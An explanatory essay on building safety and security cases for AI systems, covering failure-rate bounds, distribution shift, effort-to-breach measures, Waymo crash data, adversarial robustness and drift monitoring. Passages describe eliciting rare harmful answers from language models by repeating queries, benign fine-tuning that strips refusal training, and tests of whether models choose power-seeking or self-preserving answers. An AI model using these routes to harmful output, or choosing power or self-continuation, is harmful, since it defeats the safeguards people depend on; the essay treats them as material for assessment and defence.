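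The hospital also needs a rule for what to do if a test fails. After fixing the fault, it could start counting again from zero, or it could keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an earlier result that keeping the record is more conservative. By the simple method used here, which option is stricter depends on when the failure happens. One failure raises the number of tests needed for the same bound from 30,000 to about 47,400. If the checker failed on test 100, keeping the record would mean about 47,300 more tests, against 30,000 for a fresh start. If it failed on test 29,900, keeping the record would mean only about 17,500 more, so a fresh start would be stricter.

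A clean record is more convincing if there were already good reasons to trust the system. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two kinds of evidence. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 50% confidence that p is no higher than 1 in 100,000, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else. Here, that means p is either exactly 1 in 100,000 or just above 1 in 10,000. A checker with the lower probability would pass all 30,000 tests 74% of the time, and one with the higher probability 5% of the time. After the clean result, the assessor can therefore be at least 0.74/(0.74 + 0.05), or about 94%, confident that p is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Someone who began with only 10% confidence would reach 62% on the same tests.

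### When use no longer matches the tests

All these calculations assume that the hospital's future prescriptions will resemble last year's. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls changes to the operational profile a major challenge for every safety argument based on field testing. But if the hospital can put an upper limit on how much its prescriptions will change, it can calculate how much weaker its claim becomes.

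One such limit is total variation distance. Let P(A) be the probability that a prescription in the test belongs to some set A, and Q(A) the same probability in later use. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A) for any set A. Now let F be the set of prescriptions on which the checker fails. Since F is one of those sets, its probability can't have changed by more than d:

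Q(F) ≤ P(F) + d

The tests put P(F) at no more than 0.01%. If a change affects one prescription in a hundred, so that d is 0.01, the new bound is 1.01%, about a hundred times higher.

This could happen if the hospital opened a children's ward that supplied 1% of its prescriptions. The original tests included no children, so the checker might fail on every prescription from the new ward. It probably wouldn't, but the old tests can't rule it out.

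The other kind of limit is on how much more common any prescription becomes. Suppose an outbreak of flu changes what doctors prescribe, but no prescription becomes more than 20 times as common as before. Then Q(x) ≤ 20P(x) for each prescription x. Adding this up over all the prescriptions in F gives:

Q(F) ≤ 20P(F) = 20 × 0.01% = 0.2%

This bound is much lower than 1.01%, even though flu may have changed far more than 1% of the prescriptions. But it doesn't allow for prescriptions that had no chance of appearing in the tests, because 20 times zero is still zero. If 0.1% of prescriptions are new in this way and the rest keep to the limit of 20, the hospital can add that 0.1% to the bound and claim 0.3%.

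The two bounds can differ widely. The X-ray triage tool's miss rate was 0.3% when one urgent scan in ten came from a portable machine, and 1.3% when six in ten did. Urgent scans from portable machines had become six times as common, so the ratio bound is 6 × 0.3% = 1.8%, fairly close to the actual rate. The total variation distance was 0.5, so the bound based on it is 0.3% + 50% = 50.3%, which is too loose to be useful.

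Nobody can measure either limit over every possible prescription, because most will appear once or never, but the hospital can count prescriptions in broad classes, such as those for adults and children. Bishop and Povyakalo study how to calculate a bound when the mix of classes in the tests differs from the mix in use (*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, 2017). They note that a realistic test samples each class in proportion to its frequency in use.

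Following that principle, suppose the hospital tests 300 of the children's ward's prescriptions and finds no failures. Children now make up about 1% of both the tests and the use, so the bound for the whole hospital returns to about 1 in 10,000. Testing another 30,000 adult prescriptions instead would not have restored it. If children's prescriptions later rose to 4% of the total, the bound would rise about fourfold, and the hospital would know to test more of them.

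### When somebody is looking for the failure

Suppose the checker fails on 1 prescription in 100,000. It would have a 74% chance of passing all 30,000 of the hospital's tests, so a clean result would be likely. A hospital that handles 100,000 prescriptions a year would still have about one accidental failure a year on average.

Now suppose that a thief who wants opioids gets a copy of the checker and tries 100,000 random prescriptions on it. The chance of finding at least one failure is:

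1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

At one prescription a second, this takes 28 hours. With 300,000 tries, the chance is about 95%.

The thief can then reuse the discovery. If the checker always gives the same answer to the same prescription, 50 copies will produce 50 failures, and the hospital will have about 51 in the year instead of one. The limit of 20 no longer holds, because a prescription that might have turned up once in many years has turned up 50 times. The total variation bound still works, since the forged prescriptions are only 0.05% of the total. The hospital could use that bound against attackers if it could limit how many prescriptions each person can submit.

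The average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk from deliberate attack. A rate of 0.05% may look acceptable even if a thief succeeds every time. For some attacks, such as one meant to poison a particular patient, a single success is enough.

### Measuring attacks by effort

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether engineers could measure security the way they measure reliability. Reliability engineers usually describe accidental failures as a random process over time, which may be measured in hours of operation or number of inputs. This works because a system in use is always exposed to accidents. But a system with no attackers could run forever without an intentional breach, however weak its security. Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed measuring intentional breaches against the attacker's effort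 instead of time.

An attacker's effort includes money, skill and experience as well as hours. It also includes work that the system's owner never sees, such as practising on another copy of the system. Time alone is not an adequate measure of effort because a bribe, for example, takes only a moment to offer, but its chance of success depends on its size.

They let E be the effort needed for the next breach and defined an effort-to-breach function:

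R(e) = P(E > e)

R(e) is the probability that the system is still secure after an attacker has spent effort e. For the thief with the copied checker, effort is the number of tries, and R(100,000) is about 37%.

An owner who wants to know the chance of a breach this year also needs to know how much effort attackers will spend. Suppose R(e) = exp(−e/1,000), with e in hours. If attackers spend ten hours on the checker in a year, the chance of a breach is about 1%. If they spend 1,000 hours, it is 63%. The checker and its rate of accidental failure are the same in both cases. For this reason, Littlewood and colleagues concluded that no single process could model both accidental and intentional breaches without knowledge of how effort varies over time.

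They didn't think the difference was absolute. Reliability engineers sometimes also separate the load on a system from its failures under that load. More often they can treat load and time as the same thing, which is rarely reasonable for attacks.

The exponential curve is also a guess. It assumes that each further hour of attack is as likely to succeed as the last. Littlewood and colleagues gave reasons why the chance might fall or rise. An attacker will probably try the most promising ideas first, so later ones are less likely to work. But an attacker also learns from failure. With 100,000 possible passwords and no repeats, the first guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and after 99,990 wrong guesses the next has a 1 in 10 chance. The list of wrong guesses is valuable even before the attacker gets in, since another attacker might pay for it. R(e) also need not fall to zero, because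 some systems might withstand unlimited effort.

Because attackers learn, the operational profile also cannot stay fixed. Attackers abandon an approach once they have exhausted it, so the inputs it relied on become less likely. An attack that nobody had imagined at the start becomes possible and then likely. A test that samples from last year's attacks would give too much weight to the abandoned methods and none to the new one.

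Littlewood and colleagues doubted their own distinction, however. Nature also produces inputs that engineers could have anticipated but didn't, and to the system's owner these look much like surprises from an attacker. They even suggested that nature might be more surprising than attackers, because attackers and defenders are all human and share much of their culture.

The doubt about the profile is justified, since ordinary use doesn't have a fixed profile either. Within weeks, COVID-19 changed which patients the Epic sepsis model was scoring. But the model's errors didn't affect which patients caught the virus, whereas an attacker can choose inputs because the model misjudges them. A hospital can sample its new patients and calculate a new bound, but an attacker who learns of the new tests may avoid whatever they cover.

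The proposal has been hard to put into practice. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments on how to measure effort and reward. More than thirty years after the proposal, the FDA still rejects probabilities for attacks on medical devices. Measuring effort is still useful, because a manufacturer can report how much effort a device has withstood without estimating how much it will face.

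### The evidence each argument needs

The arguments about ordinary change and attack therefore need different tests, even when both are about the same failure.

| | Ordinary change | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of exposure | Prescriptions, miles or hours of use | The attacker's hours, money or attempts |
| Choice of inputs | In proportion to use, with extra tests in rare and new conditions | Whatever the testers think will cause a failure |
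| Details to record | Places, dates, system version and failures in each condition | Testers' effort, skill, access and knowledge of the defences |
| What a clean result supports | A bound on the failure rate while use stays similar | A claim about attackers with similar resources |
| Reasons to repeat the test | New conditions or a new version | New methods, cheaper tools, wider access or a new version |

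A useful report on attack testing of the prescription checker might say that two experienced testers, with a copy of the checker and its documentation, tried for 200 hours and couldn't get it to approve a lethal dose. "Experts tested the checker and found no problems" would be almost useless, because the experts might have spent only an afternoon on it with no access to its design.

Even the better report describes only one trial. If 20 similar teams each spent 200 hours and all failed, the 95% upper bound on the next team's chance of success would still be about 14%, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. Those 4,000 hours of work would support only a fairly weak claim about teams of the same kind. A more skilled team, or one with better software, might do the same work in an hour.

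How the testers divide their hours also matters. In the simplest model that Littlewood and colleagues considered, 100 attackers who each spend two hours are equivalent to one who spends 200, though the researchers questioned whether that was reasonable. All 100 might try the same obvious tricks, while one person working for five weeks would have time to learn how the checker behaves. If a safety case reported only the total hours, readers couldn't tell which kind of testing had been done.

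The test bound is also only one of several premises. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case claiming that an AI model wouldn't help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so a developer needed about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the overall claim (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). Barrett and colleagues expected that much confidence to be very hard to reach, especially where it depends on judgements about the future. Such judgements include both how attackers will behave next year and whether next year's patients will resemble this year's.

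### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's crash record is among the largest bodies of field evidence about an AI system. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that, in more than 270 million driverless miles, the company's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

Waymo publishes the figures behind these percentages. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

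The company used crash data from the counties where its cars operate and gave more weight to the areas where they drive most, so that the figures for human drivers reflect roughly the same operational profile. It couldn't adjust for time of day, because data on human mileage come only as yearly averages.

In an independent study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers in the same areas. They read reports of individual incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and counted those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. This figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 82%, which counts only injury crashes. The study also relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on incident reports from the companies involved.

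These results are strong evidence about the streets where the cars drove, but much weaker evidence about other conditions. Both analyses exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes, and the cities in Waymo's data get little or no snow. As with the children's ward, a large amount of evidence from one setting can't make up for having none from another.

The reduction in injury crashes also differs between cities. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Most of this gap comes from the human drivers, who had 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates were much closer, at 0.67 and 0.86. A safety case for a new city should therefore use the crash rates, since the percentage could fall even if the cars drove just as well.

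Even 271 million miles of driving isn't enough to support some claims. Waymo says fatal crashes are still too rare to compare. If none had occurred over that distance, the 95% upper bound on the rate would still be three in 271 million miles, or about 1.1 per 100 million.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that another reason for caution is that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the record because its fleet has grown so quickly, and that dividing the record by version would leave too little data for each.

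Suppose a new version of Waymo's driving software goes a million miles without an injury crash. If it were as dangerous as the average human driver, it would have about a 2% chance of doing so, so the result is good evidence that it is safer than people. But a version twice as dangerous as Waymo's earlier ones would have a 26% chance of the same record. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so the company could soon collect more evidence, but only by exposing the public to the new version.

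*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two lines of research on this problem. The first uses evidence from before a change to support claims about the new version. It assumes that the change was an improvement, which itself needs evidence. The second combines staged deployment with cautious predictions of future safety, which improve as safe miles build up.

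Before releasing a version, Waymo argues in a safety case that its cars are safe enough. It then uses the crash record to check whether the process worked, not as proof of that claim.

The record is weak evidence about attacks. It includes any crashes that hostile people caused, but nobody knows how much effort attackers made during those miles. A low crash rate might mean that the cars resist attack well or that hardly anyone tried to attack them. The crash rate also excludes attacks that stop a car without a crash, such as putting a traffic cone on the bonnet.

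### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Driving a car enough miles to support some safety claims takes years, but a language model can answer billions of questions in a day. A model may therefore show no failures on a developer's thousand test questions and still fail many times after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such failures in advance.

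A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and the method depends on this variation. The model may refuse to help with a chemical weapon 999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure this probability because a test that records only "refused" cannot distinguish 0.1% from zero.

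Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The highest probability tends to rise as the number of queries grows. If p is the highest probability among n queries, −log p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n increases tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to the number of queries in real use.

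Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.01% and the worst of 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −log p, using natural logarithms, has gone from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Extending the pattern gives:

| Number of queries | −log p | Highest probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2% |

Even if the developer has never seen a harmful answer, they can forecast that, out of 100,000 queries, the query most likely to produce one will do so about 2% of the time.

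Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's 2024 models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, because sampling many answers to every query would have taken too much compute. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

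Across all the test sizes, including tests with just 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the queries. For a safety case, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate because it makes the model look safer than it is.

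The researchers also tested ordinary instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, to see whether any led it to choose answers that gave it more power or kept it running. Their forecasts of the highest probability that any instruction would produce such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model might behave differently when it can act freely.

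This is better evidence than a count of zero failures, but it covers only an increase in the number of queries, not a change in their kind. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries and the later ones came from the same distribution, and they didn't study distribution shift. Their largest forecasts were for about a thousand times as many queries as in the test. They suggest that developers could draw test queries from earlier use, but recognise that people may start to use a model in new ways.

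The simulated attackers didn't adapt either. In Littlewood and colleagues' terms, the forecasts estimate part of an effort-to-breach function, with effort measured in queries, for an attacker who never learns. A real attacker could do better without much ingenuity. If one query has a 0.1% chance of producing the harmful answer, an attacker who knew which query it was could send it 3,000 times and have a 95% chance of success.

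The alternative is to search for harmful queries directly, by adjusting the wording to make a harmful answer more likely. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss failures by searching among the wrong queries. A failure that would never occur by chance matters little to an argument about ordinary use, but it may be the most important result in an argument about attack, because an attacker could find it the same way.

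## Whether robustness to one kind of failure carries over to the other

Testing is expensive, so a manufacturer that has shown its X-ray triage tool can cope with noisy scans would like to use that result as evidence that it can cope with doctored scans too. Research on image classifiers gives some support for this inference when the changes to the image are small and random, but little when they come from fog, new cameras or unfamiliar surroundings.

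### Random noise and the nearest error

The best evidence for a link is a piece of geometry. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, treated an image as a point in space, with one dimension for each number in the file. Random noise moves the point in a random direction, while an attacker looks for the nearest point that the model gets wrong. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each number, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let μ be the share of noisy versions that the model gets wrong. The distance d to the nearest error is then limited:

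d ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. Φ⁻¹(1%) is about −2.33, so if σ is 0.1 and μ is 1%, the limit is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

That distance is very short compared with how far the noise moves a picture. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and noise of this strength moves it by about 5.5. If the model gets one in 100 of these noisy pictures wrong, there is an error more than 20 times closer to the original picture. This is because in thousands of dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a flat cut that removes even 1% of the surface has to pass close to the centre.

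The formula requires that the noise be Gaussian, that it not change the right answer, and that μ be below one half. If the model is linear, d is the distance from the original image to the nearest error. For any other model, d is the median distance from the noisy versions, so the formula guarantees that at least half of them have an error nearby, but not that the original does. Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that most test images came close to the linear prediction. For one photograph of a panda, the model mistook 0.1% of the noisy versions for a miniature poodle. The linear formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189.

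Since the formula gives only an upper limit on d, noise tests can disprove a claim of resistance to attack but can't prove it. Better results under noise don't raise the limit much. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% raises the limit only from 0.23 to 0.37.

The same training can improve both kinds of robustness. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks on the model while it learns and teach it the right answers. Ford and colleagues found that this also made the model better at handling noise, and that training on noise gave some protection against attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 229 models on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training protected models against small random changes better than methods designed for that purpose did. Those methods gave less protection against attacks than adversarial training, but they kept higher accuracy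 on unaltered images.

### From noise to real photographs

Ford and colleagues also tested 15 types of image corruption. Adversarial training helped with blur but made the model much worse in fog and at low contrast. On the most severe contrast setting, the adversarially trained model was right 55% of the time, compared with 86% for the ordinary one. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) suggests this is because an attack usually adds fine, meaningless noise, whereas fog and blur change the whole picture in a structured way.

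A model trained on noisy images could also fail after a change that hardly anyone would notice. It classified 57% of very noisy images correctly when the researchers added the noise directly, but only 10% when they used published copies saved as compressed JPEG files. A hospital could cause the same kind of problem by changing how it stores scans, without anyone thinking of that as a change to the AI system.

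*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) was the largest early study of real photographs. It tested 204 classifiers, 86 of which used some technique meant to make them more robust. The 213 test conditions included simulated weather, attacks, and several collections of unaltered photographs that differed from the training data.

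A model that is better in general will usually also do better on new photographs, so the researchers corrected for this. They estimated how accurate an ordinary model with a given score on the old test would be on the new photographs, and called any accuracy above that level effective robustness. If a model that scores 80% on the old test would normally score 70% on the new photographs but instead scores 73%, its effective robustness is three points.

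The researchers then checked whether effective robustness on altered images predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to imitate a standard test set. For corruptions such as blur and fog, the correlation was 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models. For attacks, it was −0.05, close to zero. Only training on much larger and more varied data helped on several kinds of natural shift, though unevenly. In the best case, it reduced the fall in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

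One exception was an adversarially trained model that was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. Adversarially trained models were also steadier between neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly. On one video dataset, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points. But they started from a lower accuracy, and those built on a common design were still 8.5 points less accurate, on average, than the same design without adversarial training. A safety case that reported only the steadiness would make the less accurate model look better.

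### How training against attacks can backfire

Adversarial training can also teach a model to rely on the wrong features. Suppose a hospital usually scans its sickest patients with portable machines, which leave a small mark at the edge of the image. The mark has nothing to do with the patient's lungs, but it helps predict which scans are urgent.

In a very simple triage example, the lung's appearance has a value of +1 if the patient is urgent and −1 if not, and so does the mark. Model A uses only the lung value, while Model B averages the two. For an urgent patient scanned as usual, both models give +1. An attacker who can change the values by a total straight-line distance of b can lower A's score by b, but B's by only about 0.71b, because the change has to be split between two values. Adversarial training would therefore favour B. If the hospital then starts to scan urgent patients on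 fixed machines, the mark is missing and counts as −1. Model A still gives +1, but B gives zero, which favours neither answer.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, proved a result of this kind for linear models and then looked for it in real models. The result depends on how the attacker is limited. If the attacker may change every value by up to b, the scores of both A and B fall by b, so B has no advantage. In their analysis, adversarial training against this kind of attack increased reliance on misleading features only if those features were larger in scale than the real ones.

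One study tested 20 adversarially trained classifiers on five benchmarks. Ten were trained against attacks under one kind of limit, and ten under another. One test compared accuracy on objects pasted onto typical backgrounds with accuracy on the same objects pasted onto random ones. Nine of the ten models trained under one limit depended more on the background than ordinary models did, as did five of the ten trained under the other. For one model, random backgrounds cut accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

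Adversarial training did extra harm only when a misleading correlation, such as that between an object and its usual background, no longer held. Under blur and noise, which leave the background in place, the adversarially trained models lost about the same proportion of their accuracy as ordinary models. They lost a larger proportion than ordinary models on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in unusual positions and places. A hospital could therefore test such a model on every level of image noise and not discover that it had learned to recognise the machine that took the image.

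In later theoretical work, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found that the trade-off can reverse for attacks that may change every value a little. Training on attacked data can make a model depend less on the misleading feature if that feature is only moderately reliable in the training data, or if the real one is easier to recognise. They confirmed this with a linear classifier on artificial data. They say it's hard to measure how recognisable each feature is in real data, so a hospital probably couldn't tell in advance which result to expect.

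### Models trained on images and text

Most of these classifiers learned from labelled photographs. Newer models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of images and captions from the web, and classify a picture by choosing the description that fits it best. Their training data are far more varied, and they handle natural shifts much better, but they still aren't resistant to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports that a standard CLIP model classified 63.7% of images correctly across ten datasets, and 0.0% once an attacker could change each pixel by under 2% of its range.

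*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that allow a comparison in the other direction. TeCoA and FARE are methods of fine-tuning CLIP (training the finished model a little further) to resist attacks. The researchers instead trained their model, ΔCLIP, against attacks from the beginning.

| Model | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | ObjectNet | Paintings and other renditions | ImageNet under attack |
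|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 75.5% | 68.9% | 87.8% | 0% (higher-resolution version) |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 74.9% | 39.6% | 74.4% | 42.5% |
| CLIP with FARE | 70.8% | 43.9% | 80.2% | 35.4% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 60.0% |

TeCoA barely lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs but lowered it by 29 points on ObjectNet. Some of that loss may come from fine-tuning on ImageNet, a narrower set of pictures, and the comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on ImageNet without attacks. However, a TeCoA model trained against attacks half as strong scored higher on ObjectNet, at 47.6%, so training against attacks probably contributed to the loss. ΔCLIP did much better on both kinds of test, which suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable, but it is also a larger model trained on different data, so it's unclear how much of the improvement is due to the method.

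In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models on pictures that are hard to classify even without computed noise. Some showed an object with the wrong name stuck to it, such as a cat with a label that reads "dog". The versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks did worse than standard CLIP in most cases, and classified only 31.6% of one set of labelled objects correctly. Sticking on a wrong label is also an attack, and a more realistic one than computing a pattern of noise, so robustness to one kind of attack did not carry over even to another kind of attack. The best models overall were from the SigLIP2 family. Jia and colleagues think more varied training data may be the reason, much as Taori and colleagues found six years earlier.

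### Certified robustness

A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a model's answer won't change for any input within a defined set, so it applies whether a fault or an attacker caused the change in input.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get such a guarantee for a classifier of any design. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let p₁ be the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. No change to the image shorter than R can alter the result:

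R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With two possible answers, noise of 0.1 and a 99% majority, R is 0.23. In the example from Ford and colleagues, the same number was an upper limit on robustness, but taking a vote makes it a guaranteed minimum. The system has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level, which the developer can raise by using more samples.

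Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49% of ImageNet images against any change smaller than a distance of 0.5. A distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by about 3% each. At a distance of 3.0, they could certify 12% of images, and the heavier noise this required reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%.

Real fog is far outside these limits. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If thin mist brightens each of them by 1% of the full range, the image moves by 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. That is already beyond the largest distance in the results, though a person might not see the difference. The model may well classify the misty picture correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Cohen and colleagues showed that no proof using only the vote probabilities can extend the guarantee beyond R.

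New equipment causes the same problem, since a new X-ray detector slightly changes almost every pixel. New patients cause a different problem, because a certificate doesn't show that an answer is correct. Each certificate covers only images close to one scan. The hospital can calculate one for a new patient's scan, but it would guarantee only that the answer stays the same for nearby images. A tool trained without examples of badly scarred lungs could give a wrong answer with a large certified distance around it. The share of scans with a correct and certified answer therefore depends on the operational profile, like any other test result.

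Researchers have tried to train for more realistic sets of changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes classifiers trained with separate models that imitate natural variation, such as different levels of snow on a street sign. Their advantage over ordinary classifiers grew as conditions got harder. These results are useful evidence of robustness to snow, but they don't guarantee it, and the method requires knowing which variation to imitate.

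### Harmless fine-tuning of language models

An ordinary change to a language model can remove its protection against misuse. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests. Companies often fine-tune a model on their own examples to make it better at a particular job, and this can undo the refusal training even when the examples have nothing to do with harmful requests.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the share of harmful requests that models answered unsafely, as judged by another language model. This share was close to 0% before fine-tuning and rose to as much as 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Accuracy on science questions fell by about 10% in a comparable test, so a company that checked only whether the model still did its job could miss the problem.

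Guo and colleagues found that random training examples did about as much damage as the few unusual ones earlier researchers had blamed, whose effect on the model conflicts with its safety training. Even the examples with the least conflict did comparable damage, so companies could not prevent it just by filtering out the unusual ones. The signal to refuse was still present inside the models, but the last layers no longer acted on it, which made the damage easy to repair. A few examples of refusals restored the old behaviour, and a fixed opening phrase in the style of a refusal halved the rate of unsafe answers without any retraining. Two gentler training methods reduced the damage from small datasets but worked less well with larger ones.

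These experiments required access to the models' internals, and the leading commercial models may behave differently. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that the effect extends beyond text: fine-tuning audio models on harmless recordings raised the rate of successful attacks from single digits to as high as 87%. The researchers specially selected the recordings that produced the 87% rate, so typical data would probably do less harm.

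Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on 100 discharge letters so that it writes in the hospital's style, and the safety team finds that it does better on new letters. Nobody has attacked the model or poisoned the data, but the security case may now rest on tests done before the fine-tuning. The hospital should reopen both the safety and security cases, starting with a small test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If the rate of unsafe answers had risen to 85.7%, the chance that the model would refuse ten random harmful requests in a row would be less than one in 100 million. To detect a rise to 1%, the hospital would need about 300 requests.

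### When one body of evidence can support both claims

A safety case can use the same evidence for ordinary change and attack if the evidence covers every input in a stated set and the case shows that both kinds of change stay inside that set. A certificate for a distance of 1.0 would cover one pixel turning from black to white, whether a detector element failed or an intruder altered the file. A hospital could use service records to show that its detectors rarely lose more than one pixel between inspections. Real attackers seldom limit themselves to tiny changes, so the hospital would need a different argument, such as one based on signed images, to show that an intruder couldn't alter more than one pixel.

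Safeguards outside the model can meet the same condition more easily. For example, if radiologists can read every scan within four hours, the hospital doesn't have to define a set of images.

An average score on foggy or noisy images doesn't meet the condition, because an attacker can choose the images that the tool gets wrong. A high score against a particular attack isn't good evidence of how the tool will perform on new patients, either. In both cases the hospital needs a second test on the same version of the tool.

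A bad result on one kind of test carries over to the other more readily than a good one. If the triage tool makes mistakes in 1% of noisy scans, the security team should expect an attacker to find errors much closer to the original images than those scans are. Ford and colleagues also checked several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none of them had improved accuracy under noise. A safety team might therefore have exposed them sooner with a routine noise test, which takes much less effort than a skilled attack. A noise test can also raise a false alarm. One model for reading handwritten digits had become more resistant to small attacks, although it was no better under noise.

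## Whether monitoring can tell ordinary change from attack

Tests can't cover everything that will happen to an AI system, so its operators also have to monitor it in use. Most monitors are designed to detect drift, but an attack can set off the same alarms or none at all. Staff who misjudge the cause may choose a repair that makes things worse.

### Checking the equipment and the inputs

The simplest monitor is a sensor that checks itself. An X-ray detector can take a picture with the beam off, which should be almost uniformly dark, and count the bright pixels. This check needs no labels (right answers supplied by a person), and it can reveal a failing detector before the fault affects a patient. If the limit on bright pixels is too strict, the check raises false alarms, for example when a warm room makes a healthy detector slightly noisier. It can't detect a change in the patients, or an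 image that an intruder alters after it leaves the detector.

A two-sample test compares a batch of old inputs with a batch of new ones and calculates how likely such a difference would be if nothing had changed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of doing this with images. An image contains too many numbers to test one by one, so most of the methods first reduce each image to a few numbers.

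The best method overall compared an ordinary classifier's outputs on old and new pictures. A model that sorts pictures into ten classes gives ten probabilities for each picture. For each class, the test plots the share of old pictures with a probability below each value, does the same for the new pictures, and measures the widest gap between the two curves. Running ten tests gives ten chances of a false alarm, so each has to meet a stricter limit, 0.5% instead of 5%.

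When a simulated change affected every picture, this method detected it in 61% of trials with 50 new pictures and 84% with 1,000. When the change affected one picture in ten, it detected the change in 24% and 54% of trials, respectively. Rabanser and colleagues don't offer the method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

The test needs no labels, but it also detects harmless changes. It raised an alarm on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets should differ only by chance. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, a real difference that did not harm the classifier. To judge whether a shift matters, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the new inputs that look least like the old ones and checking the model's answers on those. This takes far fewer labels than checking every input.

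More data makes harmless alarms more common. Suppose a country's pharmacies send a million prescriptions a day to one AI checker. A single test of this kind, comparing a million old prescriptions with a million new ones, raises an alarm when the gap between the curves reaches about 0.2 percentage points. The ordinary difference between Sunday's and Monday's prescriptions is probably larger than that.

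### Tracking the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argued that a monitor should warn of harmful shifts, ignore harmless ones, and let staff check continuously without increasing the chance of a false alarm. With ordinary statistical tests, repeated checks do increase that chance. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day has a 79% chance of at least one in 30 days (1 − 0.95^30).

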